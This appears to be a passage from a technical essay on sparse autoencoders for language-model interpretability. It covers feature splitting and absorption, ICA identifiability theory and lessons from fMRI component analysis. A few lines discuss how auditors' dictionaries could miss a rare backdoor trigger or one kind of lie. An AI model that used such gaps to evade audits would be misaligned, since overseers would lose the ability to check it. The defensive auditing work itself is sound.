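Every dictionary leaves a reconstruction error, x − x̂. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Each had 35 to 44 features active on average. The mean squared error was 2.72 for the narrowest dictionary and 1.14 for the widest, so a 128-fold increase in width removed a little over half of the error.

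They also measured how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its original activations. On a scale where 0 is the model's loss with the activations set to zero and 1 is its normal loss, the score rose from 0.915 to 0.980. Scores on this scale run high because zeroing the residual stream destroys everything the earlier layers have computed. If the normal loss were 3 and the zeroed loss 10, a score of 0.98 would mean a loss of 3.14, or nearly 5% worse, from replacing the activations at a single layer. Errors also build up when researchers replace many layers. Barez and colleagues report that an 18-layer model with every MLP layer replaced by a cross-layer transcoder's reconstruction matched the original model's top prediction on only about half of the prompts.

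Some of the error comes from concepts that a narrow dictionary lacks. The 1,536-feature dictionary for GPT-2 had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the 768-feature one had nothing similar. On text where that feature was active, the narrow dictionary's error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The wider dictionary's error was also higher on this text, but by only half as much.

The loss averages over all tokens, so a direction that the model rarely uses contributes little to it, and training may never give that direction a feature. This is a problem for an auditor looking for a rare trigger. The loss also penalises large errors even when no later layer depends on them. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned some of their dictionaries to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations, which should favour features that affect the output. In experiments on a single behaviour,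 researchers often add the reconstruction error back so that the model behaves exactly as before, but part of the computation then passes through a vector that nobody has described.

### Feature splitting

As a dictionary gets wider, one feature often splits into several. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters in a wider dictionary. Chanin and colleagues found a dictionary with separate features for words beginning with a capital "L" and words beginning with a lowercase "l". They do not think this is necessarily a problem, because both features are easy to recognise and some tasks need the distinction.

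Splitting becomes a problem if the general feature disappears and the model was using the general concept. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for full stops, commas and question marks. Each new direction includes some of the old "punctuation" direction, but no single unit stands for punctuation any more. An auditor would have to notice what the specific features have in common.

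### How a specific feature absorbs a general one

In feature absorption, the general feature remains in the dictionary but stops activating in some of the cases it should cover. Chanin and colleagues named the problem and showed that the sparsity penalty causes it whenever one concept always occurs with another.

Let s and t be perpendicular directions of length 1, where s represents "begins with S" and t represents whatever else is particular to the word "short". If we ignore everything else about the words, the activation vector is s for "sand" and s + t for "short". A dictionary could learn s and t separately, or it could keep s, replace t with the merged direction (s + t)/√2, and leave the "begins with S" feature off when the word is "short".

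| Word | Separate: "begins with S", "short" | L1 penalty | Merged: "begins with S", "short" | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sand | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| short | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both versions reconstruct both words perfectly, so training favors the merged one, which has the lower sparsity penalty. Suppose that 25 of every 100 tokens begin with S and 5 of those are "short". Merging lowers the L1 penalty on each "short" from 2 to about 1.41, so the total falls from 30 to about 27.1. TopK also favors merging, because merging reduces the number of active features on "short" from two to one and frees a place for another feature. The figure of 1.41 follows a derivation in *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which keeps every direction at length 1. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, the merged direction can be longer, and the penalty on "short" falls from 2 to 1.

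A small change to the encoder is enough to produce the exception. If the row for "begins with S" is s − t, its dot product is 1 with "sand" and 0 with "short".

Chanin and colleagues found this exception in Gemma-2-2B, an earlier Google model. One feature activated on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word activated instead. The "short" feature pointed only about a fifth as much in the "begins with S" direction as the main feature did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but ablating it had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "begins with S" part from its direction. So the model was using the information that "short" begins with S, and an auditor who watched only the "begins with S" feature would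 have missed this.

Every dictionary tested showed some absorption, and wider and sparser ones showed more. The evidence comes from features for words' first letters, where it is easy to check which words a feature should cover, but many other concepts are hierarchical too. A feature that seems to detect deception could fail to activate on one kind of lie because that kind has its own feature, and the examples that activate the general feature most strongly would not reveal the gap.

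### No single correct dictionary

These defects might be temporary if dictionaries converged on the model's true parts as they grew. Leask and colleagues tested whether this happens. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further.

Researchers tested whether narrower dictionaries were complete by adding features from wider ones. Some of the added features improved the reconstruction, which means that the narrower dictionaries had missed information. Others made it worse because they duplicated existing features, though they could replace those features. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size.

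Wider dictionaries have the opposite problem. A dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. With nine, it can use one feature for each combination and activate only one at a time, which is sparser even if the model handles colour and shape separately. Leask and colleagues looked for such combined features by training a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The second SAE expressed each direction as a sum of about four of its own 2,304 features. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

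The second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so these parts do not fully account for "Einstein". There is also no more reason to treat the parts as the model's own units, since they come from another dictionary with its own width and sparsity. The feature for the Android operating system, for example, had "Californian cities" as one of its parts, which is an understandable association but hardly a component of the concept. The experiment therefore gives more reason to doubt the large dictionary than to trust the small one. Leask and colleagues studied only two fairly small models and are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several widths and choosing one to suit the task.

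Within the MLP layers, neurons are unique and complete in this sense, but whether each one is indivisible in meaning is a separate matter.

### Nested dictionaries and other repairs

The best-known repair for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues arranged 65,536 features in order and required the first 2,048 to reconstruct the activations alone, then the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and finally all of them:

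loss = sum over the five sizes m of ‖x − reconstruction from the first m features‖²

Suppose that "begins with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" is not. The vector for "short" is s + t, whose squared length is 2. The smallest dictionary's squared error on that word is 1 if "begins with S" is active and 2 if it is inactive. A feature has the same activation at all five dictionary sizes, so leaving "begins with S" inactive on "short" in the larger dictionaries now also increases the smallest one's error.

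On the first-letter test in Gemma-2-2B, with 40 features active on average, Matryoshka dictionaries had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. They needed one feature per letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. But they explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training for *Gemma Scope 2*.

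Jin and colleagues add a penalty on pairs of features with similar directions. The separate directions s and t incur no penalty because they are at right angles, but the merged direction is penalized because it overlaps with s. In their tests on Gemma-2-2B, the penalty reduced absorption without harming reconstruction. Matryoshka dictionaries had even less absorption but reconstructed less accurately. The penalty's mathematical guarantee depends on a condition that held in 88.1% of the absorbed pairs they checked. They also warn that the penalty may suppress features that are similar for good reason.

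Neither repair produces a canonical set of features. The researchers chose the five sizes in the Matryoshka loss, and different sizes would presumably change which features are treated as general and which as specific. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Where a list of neurons falls short

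An auditor checking whether a model has inferred a user's age may find little in the neurons at the relevant token, because attention can copy that information from an earlier token into the residual stream, where individual coordinates have no special meaning. A dictionary trained on the residual stream or the attention output can provide a unit that represents the information. If the auditor can already name the concept and has labelled examples, a probe often works better. No dictionary that Chanin and colleagues tested matched a probe at detecting a token's first letter. Dictionaries are more useful when the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

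Sparse dictionaries also let the auditor choose the level of detail, whereas training fixes how general or specific a model's neurons are. An auditor could survey many conversations using a dictionary of 16,000 broad features, notice a feature for insecure code, and then use a dictionary of a million features for the same layer to see which kinds of insecure code it distinguishes.

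## When mixed signals can be separated

Leask and colleagues found no single correct dictionary for GPT-2. Whether better training could change that depends on whether the hidden parts are identifiable, meaning that the data and the statistical model's assumptions determine them uniquely, apart from trivial changes such as order and scale. If many dictionaries fit the activations equally well, more data and computing power won't help an auditor choose which one to trust. Statisticians worked out much of the theory for independent component analysis (ICA), an older method that splits mixed signals into parts that are as statistically independent as possible and that neuroscientists have long used on brain recordings.

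### Two speakers and two microphones

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce the method with two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, s₁ and s₂, with weights that depend on its distance from each speaker:

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂

x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

In matrix form, this is x = As. If A were known, we could solve the two equations for the voices, but in ICA both A and s are unknown. A sparse dictionary has the same form, with feature directions as the columns of A and feature activations as the sources s. But the standard ICA model has as many sources as measurements, whereas a dictionary usually has many more features than dimensions.

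The scale, sign and order of the sources cannot be determined from the recordings. Doubling s₁ and halving the first column of A leaves x unchanged, so we cannot tell from the recordings how loud a speaker was. Reversing the signs of a source and its column, or reordering the sources and columns together, also leaves x unchanged. Researchers therefore set every source's variance to 1 and accept any sign and order. These ambiguities are harmless because none of them mixes one voice with the other.

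Suppose each source is uniformly distributed between −√3 and √3, which gives it a variance of 1. If we plot s₁ against s₂, the points fill a square. Hyvärinen and Oja mix the sources with x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ and x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂, which turns the square into a parallelogram with sides along the columns of the mixing matrix A, (2, 2) and (3, 1). Most ICA algorithms then "whiten" the data, stretching and turning it until the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The parallelogram becomes a square again, but tilted at an unknown angle.

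With two sources, whitening reduces four unknown numbers to one. With n sources, it reduces n² unknowns to n(n − 1)/2. Correlations cannot determine the remaining unknowns because whitened data stays white under any rotation (Hyvärinen, 2013, *Independent component analysis*).

### Finding the angle

A sum of independent variables usually has a distribution closer to the Gaussian, or bell curve, than the variables themselves. Mixing therefore makes signals more Gaussian, and an algorithm can undo it by looking for the least Gaussian directions. One measure is excess kurtosis, which for a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1 is:

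kurt(y) = average of y⁴ − 3

It is 0 for a Gaussian variable. For the uniform source, the average of s⁴ is 9/5, so the kurtosis is −1.2. If y lies at an angle θ to the first source's axis, then y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ, and because the sources are independent:

kurt(y) = cos⁴θ × kurt(s₁) + sin⁴θ × kurt(s₂)

At 45°, both cos⁴θ and sin⁴θ are ¼, so the kurtosis for two uniform sources is −0.6. The table also includes the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, somewhat like the activations of a sparse feature.

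| Angle from first source | Two uniform | Two Laplace | First uniform, second Gaussian | Two Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.2 | 3 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 22.5° | −0.9 | 2.25 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 45° | −0.6 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 67.5° | −0.9 | 2.25 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 90° | −1.2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

For two uniform or two Laplace sources, the kurtosis is furthest from zero at 0° and 90°, which are the true axes. For two Gaussian sources, it is zero at every angle. No other measure would reveal the axes either, because the joint density depends only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the centre, so the cloud of points looks the same in every direction. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, describe this as an old problem in statistics. In factor analysis, which traditionally assumes Gaussian factors, researchers can rotate the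 factors without worsening the fit.

The sources can still be separated if one of them is Gaussian. In the fourth column of the table, the uniform source still stands out at 0°, and the Gaussian one must be at right angles to it. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, proved more generally that A is unique up to order, sign and scale if the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian. According to *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation*, Comon used the Darmois–Skitovitch theorem. Under this theorem, if two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, then every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian.

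After whitening, any other solution is a rotation or reflection of the true sources. If its components are also independent, each non-Gaussian source can appear in only one of them. This covers every source except perhaps one, and because rotations and reflections preserve right angles, that last source can only go in the remaining component. The other solution therefore consists of the original sources, perhaps in a different order or with some signs reversed.

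When several sources are Gaussian, only those sources can't be separated from each other. If three of ten sources are Gaussian, the other seven can still be recovered individually, but the three Gaussian ones can be recovered only as a three-dimensional space in which no set of axes is better than another. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in SAEs, where features that don't reappear when training starts from a different seed still tend to lie in a space that does. Two auditors might therefore agree on a region of activation space but divide it into different units.

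Comon's result assumes unlimited data and an algorithm that finds the best solution. In real data, a few extreme observations can dominate the kurtosis, so common algorithms use less sensitive measures. Most also start from a random point and can get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, as Hyvärinen warns. Two runs can therefore produce different solutions even when the model is identifiable, so different dictionaries from two SAEs do not by themselves prove that no unique dictionary exists.

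### Independent parts need not be sparse

Identifiability also does not guarantee that the answer is right. Hyvärinen gives an example of data that is uncorrelated but not independent, with four equally likely points: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If one coordinate is 1, the other must be 0. Rotating the axes by 45° turns the points into (±0.71, ±0.71), with all four sign combinations equally likely, so the new coordinates are independent.

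ICA would therefore return the turned axes, where both parts are always active. A method based on sparsity would return the original axes, where only one part is active at a time. Both sets of axes describe the data perfectly, and each method's answer is unique up to order and sign. We cannot tell from the data which axes are right, because either two independent switches or two mutually exclusive events could have produced these points.

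Concepts in text are seldom independent, so it matters how much dependence the theory allows. In *Beyond independent component analysis*, Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) proved that A generally remains identifiable under pairwise mean independence, which requires only that the value of one source never changes the expected value of another. Two signals can therefore still vary in magnitude together. Independence can't be relaxed further in their framework, because dropping this requirement for even one source relative to one other generally makes A unidentifiable. Under mean independence, it is also no longer enough for the sources to be non-Gaussian. One sufficient condition is that all the sources have different kurtosis values after each is scaled to a variance of 1, which the two uniform sources would not meet.

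This relaxation helps little when concepts are simply present or absent. The expected value of such a concept is its probability of being present, so if no other concept can change that value, each pair must still be independent. "Begins with S" is always present when the word is "short", so these two concepts are far from independent. A sparse dictionary has to rely on sparsity instead.

### More sources than measurements

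With three voices and two microphones, A has more columns than rows, so it has no inverse. Statisticians can sometimes still estimate its columns, but even knowing A exactly would not be enough to recover the voices.

The pentagon from the toy model of superposition has the same problem. Concepts 1 and 3 together produce the same vector as concept 2 alone at an activation of 0.62, so a method that selects the sparsest explanation will wrongly select concept 2.

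A vector can come from only one set of activations with at most k active features if every set of 2k feature directions is linearly independent. If two different sets of activations produced the same vector, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero, which linear independence rules out. A plane has at most two linearly independent directions, so in the pentagon the activations are guaranteed to be unique only when at most one concept is active. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, the limit would be 2,048 active features, but only with perfect measurements and unlimited computing power.

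### Nonlinear mixing

If the sources pass through an arbitrary nonlinear function instead of a matrix, knowing that they are independent does almost nothing to identify them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998) that there are always infinitely many solutions, which differ by much more than order and scale. Their construction starts with any two variables and finds a function of both that is independent of the first. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) also covers this construction.

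Suppose we replace each person's weight with their weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height, people are spread evenly over the percentiles, so percentile is independent of height. No information is lost, because height and percentile together determine weight. Height would therefore count as a true source under ICA's independence criterion. But if we instead replaced height with its percentile among people of the same weight, weight would count as a true source. Requiring the sources to be non-Gaussian doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because a nonlinear function can give a component any distribution.

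The solution can be unique again if researchers know more about the sources. They might record another variable, such as the time or a class label, that changes the sources' distributions but leaves the sources independent of one another at each of its values. Suppose the height data came from people labeled as children or adults. Percentiles from the combined population would generally not be independent of height among the children alone, so the false solution would fail. Hyvärinen's *Publications* also lists a 2017 method that uses each source's dependence on its own past.

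### The case for a linear mixture

Although a language model is a highly nonlinear function of its input, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue in *From superposition to sparse codes* that training largely removes the nonlinearity that would make separating its mixed signals hopeless. They rely on a theorem about networks trained to classify objects. Under certain assumptions about how the data arise, a network that reaches the lowest possible loss represents the variables behind the data up to a linear transformation, which leaves the x = As problem.

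In one image model, for example, adding the representation of an elephant to that of a pink ball gave roughly the representation of a picture containing both. Across ten such examples, the summed representations were significantly closer than a baseline to the representation of the combined picture. When the same comparison was made in pixels, the sums were not significantly closer than the baseline.

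For the linear problem, Klindt and colleagues turn to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. With N possible concepts, of which at most K are active at once, recovery succeeds with high probability if the number of dimensions M satisfies:

M > C × K log(N/K)

If the constant C were 1, a million concepts with 100 active at once would need about 920 dimensions. Ten million concepts with 100 active would need only about 1,150. A million concepts with 1,000 active would need about 6,900, which is more than Llama-3.1-8B has. A model can therefore store a huge number of concepts in a recoverable way as long as few are active at once.

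Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem about classifiers assumes as many dimensions as variables, while superposition occurs when there are fewer dimensions than variables. They also acknowledge that the compressed sensing bound assumes the directions are already known, while an auditor has to learn them. Finally, they note that simple addition loses information about which properties belong together. "Blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" have the same sum whether the triangle is blue or red, so a model that can tell the two scenes apart must represent more than the sum. The argument makes it plausible that a sparse dictionary could recover the right directions, but it doesn't show that an SAE will.

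### When a sparse dictionary is identifiable

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) start from a weaker requirement. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if any two training runs on unlimited data would give approximately the same directions and activations, up to order and sign. This agreement is necessary for finding the model's true concepts, because two different answers cannot both be correct, but it is not sufficient.

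The directions must be different enough for their activations to be distinguishable. With D for the matrix of directions and f for the activations, the standard condition is:

(1 − δ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Df‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖f‖²

If δ is small, different sparse activations always produce clearly different vectors. For two directions of length 1, δ is the absolute value of their dot product. If the dot product is 0.99, activating one feature instead of the other moves the reconstruction by only 0.14, so a fairly small reconstruction error can hide the swap. For neighbours in the pentagon, whose dot product is 0.31, the same swap moves the reconstruction by 1.17.

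The condition has to hold for every combination of features that could be active, and a dictionary of 4,096 features with 40 active has more than 10⁹⁶ combinations. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for features that are active in some pair of inputs from the data. This makes the condition possible to estimate, but the guarantee covers only inputs from the same distribution, so an auditor worried about a rare trigger would want a broader guarantee.

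The data must also be varied. For every feature, there must be two inputs whose active sets share only that feature. The proof uses these pairs to find each feature's direction. Inputs with the same 40 active features lie near a flat, 40-dimensional patch of the activation space, and if two such patches meet in a single line, that line is the direction of the shared feature. The strengths of the features must vary too, because if two features were always active in the same proportion, the data would reveal only their sum.

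A dictionary with separate features for "short" and "begins with S" fails the requirement on active sets, because any two inputs that activate "short" also activate "begins with S". A dictionary that has absorbed "begins with S" into "short" can meet the requirement, because "short" then activates without "begins with S". Two auditors could therefore find exactly the same features, with the same mistake in them.

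Nelson and colleagues checked their proof in Lean, a computer proof assistant, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and discovered that their original condition on varying strengths was too weak. It guaranteed varied inputs with the same active features in one SAE, but the second SAE might use different sets of features for those inputs, leaving no common patch to compare. They strengthened the condition and repaired the proof. Lean has checked the main argument, but not the step that derives its starting assumptions from the new condition.

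### Where sparse autoencoders fall short

Nelson and colleagues identify three properties of SAEs that make mixed signals harder to separate. Most SAEs allow only positive activations, so representing a direction and its opposite takes two features with a dot product near −1, which is as bad for the separation condition as two identical directions. Training also isn't designed to keep directions apart. Finally, the encoder is too simple because it scores each feature separately, even though the right activation for one feature depends on how much of the vector the others account for.

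Even two SAEs with the same dictionary can activate different features for the same input. Suppose a dictionary has four directions in a plane, at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°. The vector (1, 1) is the sum of the outer two directions, each with an activation of 1, and also of the inner two, each with an activation of about 0.73. Both descriptions are exact and use two active features, so a TopK rule with k = 2 doesn't favour either. An L1 penalty would favour the inner pair, but only because it measures sparsity by the sum of the activations. Nelson and colleagues prove a general version of this for larger dictionaries, though their theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, not that training produces them.

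They propose a repair for each problem: activations of either sign, a penalty for poorly separated directions, and an encoder that revises its answer five times. They tested these on synthetic data with 4,096 true directions in 768 dimensions. When the true directions were independent of one another, matched directions from two runs of a standard TopK SAE had an average cosine similarity of about 0.61. With all three repairs, the average was 0.999. The test somewhat favoured the repairs because the true activations took both signs, and a standard SAE cannot represent negative ones directly. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the fully repaired version had the lowest reconstruction error, but its runs agreed with one another less than the standard SAE's did.

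The theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only when the reconstruction error is tiny. With 40 active features and inputs scaled to length 1, the proof requires an error below about 0.007, even if the directions are perfectly separated. The standard SAE's typical error on Pythia-160M was about 0.4. The requirement may be much stricter than necessary, since the repaired SAE reached near-perfect agreement on synthetic data with an error of about 0.03. Still, no current guarantee of uniqueness comes close to covering the SAEs that auditors use. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining disagreement on real activations comes largely from the difficulty of optimisation.

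### Axes that need no estimation

Neurons avoid the problem of uniqueness because the architecture fixes their axes, but a single neuron may still mix several signals. Similarly, two people will always agree about which microphone is microphone 1 and what it recorded, even though the recording may contain both voices.

Klindt and colleagues argue that we should expect neurons to mix concepts. If the activations are a linear transformation of the concepts, each concept has its own neuron only if the transformation just reorders and rescales them, and almost all linear transformations do more than that. This is a good argument about the residual stream. But an MLP layer has a privileged basis, so training may favour transformations that keep concepts apart, even though they are rare among all possible ones.

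Some of the evidence for sparse coding has the same limitation. Klindt and colleagues cite an experiment in which people looked for the word that did not belong in a list. They were right 57% of the time when the lists came from the coordinates of word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words, and 71% when the lists came from a sparse code. But embedding coordinates are largely arbitrary, like those of the residual stream, so the comparison is weak evidence about neurons.

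A neuron's axis can also stand out statistically without the neuron having one meaning. Suppose two neurons each receive the sum of many unrelated concepts, so that their inputs are close to independent Gaussian variables. Before the nonlinearity, the neurons' axes don't stand out. After a ReLU, the excess kurtosis is about 2.4 along each neuron's axis and 1.2 halfway between them, so ICA would recover the two neurons exactly, even though each still responds to many unrelated concepts.

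## Independent components in brain imaging

Neuroscientists had to choose units long before anyone tried to interpret a language model, and many have used ICA to do so since the 1990s. They started with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. An electrode makes a poor unit because, as Hyvärinen notes, it measures a weighted sum of the activity of many brain areas, much as a microphone picks up several voices. In 1996, Scott Makeig and colleagues used Infomax, an ICA algorithm that Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski had published the year before, to separate eye movements and muscle noise from brain activity in EEG recordings.

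Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) followed two years later. An fMRI scanner divides the brain into thousands of small blocks, or voxels, and measures changes in blood oxygen in each every few seconds. Blood oxygen rises when nearby nerve cells are active. Researchers typically built a reference signal that rose and fell with the subject's task and marked every voxel whose signal correlated with it. McKeown, Makeig and colleagues (1998), in *Analysis of fMRI Data by Blind Separation Into Independent Spatial Components*, objected that a task usually changes a voxel's signal by less than 10%. Most of the signal comes from other sources, such as arousal, head movement, the pulse and the scanner itself. Correlation also finds only time courses the researcher thought to look for.

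### One scan, 144 components

In most of McKeown and colleagues' scans, the subject spent six minutes alternating between two tasks every 40 seconds. One was to name the colour of a rectangle. The other, known as the Stroop task, was to name the ink colour of a mismatched word, such as "red" printed in blue. Each scan produced a table with 144 rows, one per time point, and a column for every voxel. ICA splits this table into components, each with a map of the brain and a time course:

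signal at time t in voxel v = sum over components of (strength at time t × map value at voxel v)

In each of eight scans, exactly one component closely followed the alternation between tasks. Its map generally overlapped the areas that correlation had found and added some frontal areas that correlation had missed. Other components followed the task only briefly, drifted slowly or looked like noise.

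ICA returned 144 components because the scan had 144 time points. The algorithm extracts one component per time point unless the researcher compresses the data first, so a longer scan would have produced more. McKeown and colleagues assigned a voxel to a component if its value was more than two standard deviations from the component map's average, a cutoff they said had no definite statistical interpretation.

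### Independent in space or in time

McKeown and colleagues used spatial ICA, which requires the maps to be independent, so that knowing a voxel's value in one map does not help predict its value in another. Temporal ICA instead requires the time courses to be independent, and it can split the same recording into different components.

Suppose that A and B are maps of two brain areas, with the value 1 inside the area and 0 outside. Each area covers 10% of the voxels, and they overlap in 1%, which makes the maps independent. At each time point, A has strength u + v and B has strength u − v, where u is randomly 2 or −2 and v is randomly 1 or −1. The recording is then:

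(u + v)A + (u − v)B = u(A + B) + v(A − B)

On the left, the maps are independent but the time courses have a correlation of 0.6. On the right, the time courses are independent but the maps are not, because any voxel that is 2 in A + B must be 0 in A − B. Spatial ICA would return the two areas, while temporal ICA would return their joint activity and the balance between them. Both decompositions reproduce the recording exactly, and each is the unique solution under its own independence assumption.

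Early researchers tried both spatial and temporal ICA. The *Bibliography on Independent Component Analysis* lists McKeown and colleagues' work as spatial and Biswal and Ulmer's 1999 study, *Blind source separation of multiple signal sources of fMRI data sets*, as temporal. Spatial ICA became the usual choice for fMRI partly because detecting departures from independence takes many samples, and a scan usually has far more voxels than time points. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation*, report that each kind works well when its assumption holds, but a researcher seldom knows in advance which assumption does.

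A sparse dictionary for a language model involves a similar choice. Training limits how many features are active on each token, but not how many neurons contribute to a feature's direction. In this respect it resembles temporal ICA, with tokens in place of time points.

### How many components to request

Researchers now usually compress the data and request a fixed number of components, called the model order. Wylie, Kronberg and colleagues tested how much this number matters in *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome* (2021). They ran spatial ICA on resting scans from 1,084 healthy people, using every model order from 2 to 10, then steps of 10 up to 300. At low orders, they compared the components with standard maps of brain networks. For each of three maps, the table gives the strongest correlation with any component. The default mode network is more active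 at rest than during most tasks, and the somatomotor network handles movement and touch.

| Components requested | Default mode | Somatomotor | Visual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.42 | −0.09 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

When the analysis used two components, one combined visual and attention areas, and the other combined control areas with parts of the default mode network. As the number of components rose, large networks split, as features do in wider dictionaries. The visual network began to divide into areas for central and peripheral vision at five components, and the somatomotor network had divided into face and body areas by ten.

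But splitting does not explain all the results. The somatomotor network was missing at orders two and three, then appeared complete at order four. A control network that spanned both hemispheres at order seven had only its right half at order eight, and the left half returned at order nine. No component matched the standard map of the limbic network at any order up to ten.

Wylie and colleagues requested two components, subtracted the more stable one from the data and repeated the analysis. The somatomotor network appeared after three rounds. A researcher who relied on a single run with three components could have wrongly concluded that the network did not exist. An auditor who wants to show that a model lacks some mechanism could make the same mistake.

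The components also depend on how much the data is compressed. When Wylie and colleagues kept 30 dimensions of the data instead of two but still requested two components, they got an entirely different pair that was not centred on grey matter. High orders brought in more noise. Despite earlier cleaning, a component from white matter appeared at order 30 and one from cerebrospinal fluid at order 50. Some components at high orders were just intense spots a few voxels wide, a known sign of overfitting, but simple checks on a map's size and intensity identified them.

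Wylie and colleagues conclude that no model order is inherently better than another, because the brain works at many scales. That reasonably explains why large networks split into smaller ones, but not why half a network vanished at order eight. The researchers attribute such gaps to limits of the algorithm.

The choice of scans can also determine what ICA finds. In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) reanalysed scans of people looking at pictures of faces, houses, cats and other categories. ICA returned one component for looking at pictures in general and none for particular categories. They then spliced together the scans for one category at a time and ran ICA on each set. The category could be identified from the resulting maps 89% of the time with Infomax and 82% with FastICA, another popular algorithm.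 When they excluded the voxels that responded most strongly to the categories being compared, accuracy was still 80% and 73%. The usual cutoff for displaying a map would have removed more than 60% of the remaining voxels and most of this information.

### Repeated runs and other brains

Because Infomax and FastICA can return a different answer on each run, researchers often check them with Icasso, which runs the algorithm many times and groups similar components from different runs into clusters. It measures similarity by the absolute value of the correlation between two components, since their signs are arbitrary. Each cluster then gets a stability index:

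stability = average similarity within the cluster − average similarity to components outside it

If a component's copies have an average similarity of 0.95 to one another and 0.03 to everything else, its index is 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92. A perfectly reproducible component that resembles no other has an index of 1. Icasso can rerun the algorithm from different starting points, which tests the algorithm's reliability, or on resampled data, which also tests whether the result depends on a few observations.

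Wei, Bao and Fan (2022), in *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis*, compared four algorithms on scans of two people, using random starting points. One person received mild electrical stimulation, and the other moved a foot or imagined moving it. Wei and colleagues requested 12 components from the first scan and 8 from the second, and ran Icasso with 10 different repetition counts, from 10 to 100. At each algorithm's best setting, Infomax had median stability indices of 0.984 and 0.995, compared with 0.952 and 0.990 for FastICA. These differences were not statistically significant.

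The algorithms differed more clearly in how many members each cluster had. If an algorithm finds a component in every run, that component's cluster should have exactly one member per run. All of Infomax's clusters did, but 21 of FastICA's 120 clusters for the first scan and 6 of its 80 for the second did not. Wei and colleagues recommend Infomax with ten repetitions, and more repetitions made no significant difference. The comparison used scans of only two people, and clusters from the same scan are not independent evidence, so the results support the advice to repeat a run more strongly than they support the ranking of the algorithms.

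Larger datasets help keep components stable. Wylie and colleagues resampled their 1,084 subjects 50 times at each order they tested this way, and median stability stayed above 0.95 even with 300 components. Earlier studies with less data had advised against requesting more than about 70. But some components were unstable at orders as low as 30, where the lowest stability index was 0.66. Some of these were probably networks close to the order at which they split, so they came out whole in some samples and divided in others.

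However, stability is only weak evidence that a result is correct. Five other algorithms that Wei and colleagues studied return the same answer on every run, so they would pass any test that varies the random starting point, even if the answer was wrong. Repeated runs on one scan also share that scan's peculiarities.

Hyvärinen therefore recommends comparing components across separate datasets, such as different subjects or sessions, or two halves of one recording. If similar components appear in each, they are more likely to reflect something real. The statistical test is whether the components match more closely than they would if ICA had chosen a random rotation after whitening. Hyvärinen considers it less useful to test whether the components are independent, because ICA often works well even when they are far from independent.

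Checking whether a component recurs across people is a better test than repeating a run, but an artefact can pass it too. Everyone in a scanner has a pulse and moves a little, so components for these will recur. Researchers also tend to request the same number of components from every subject, so they cannot learn from the comparison what they missed by choosing that number.

### Independence or sparsity

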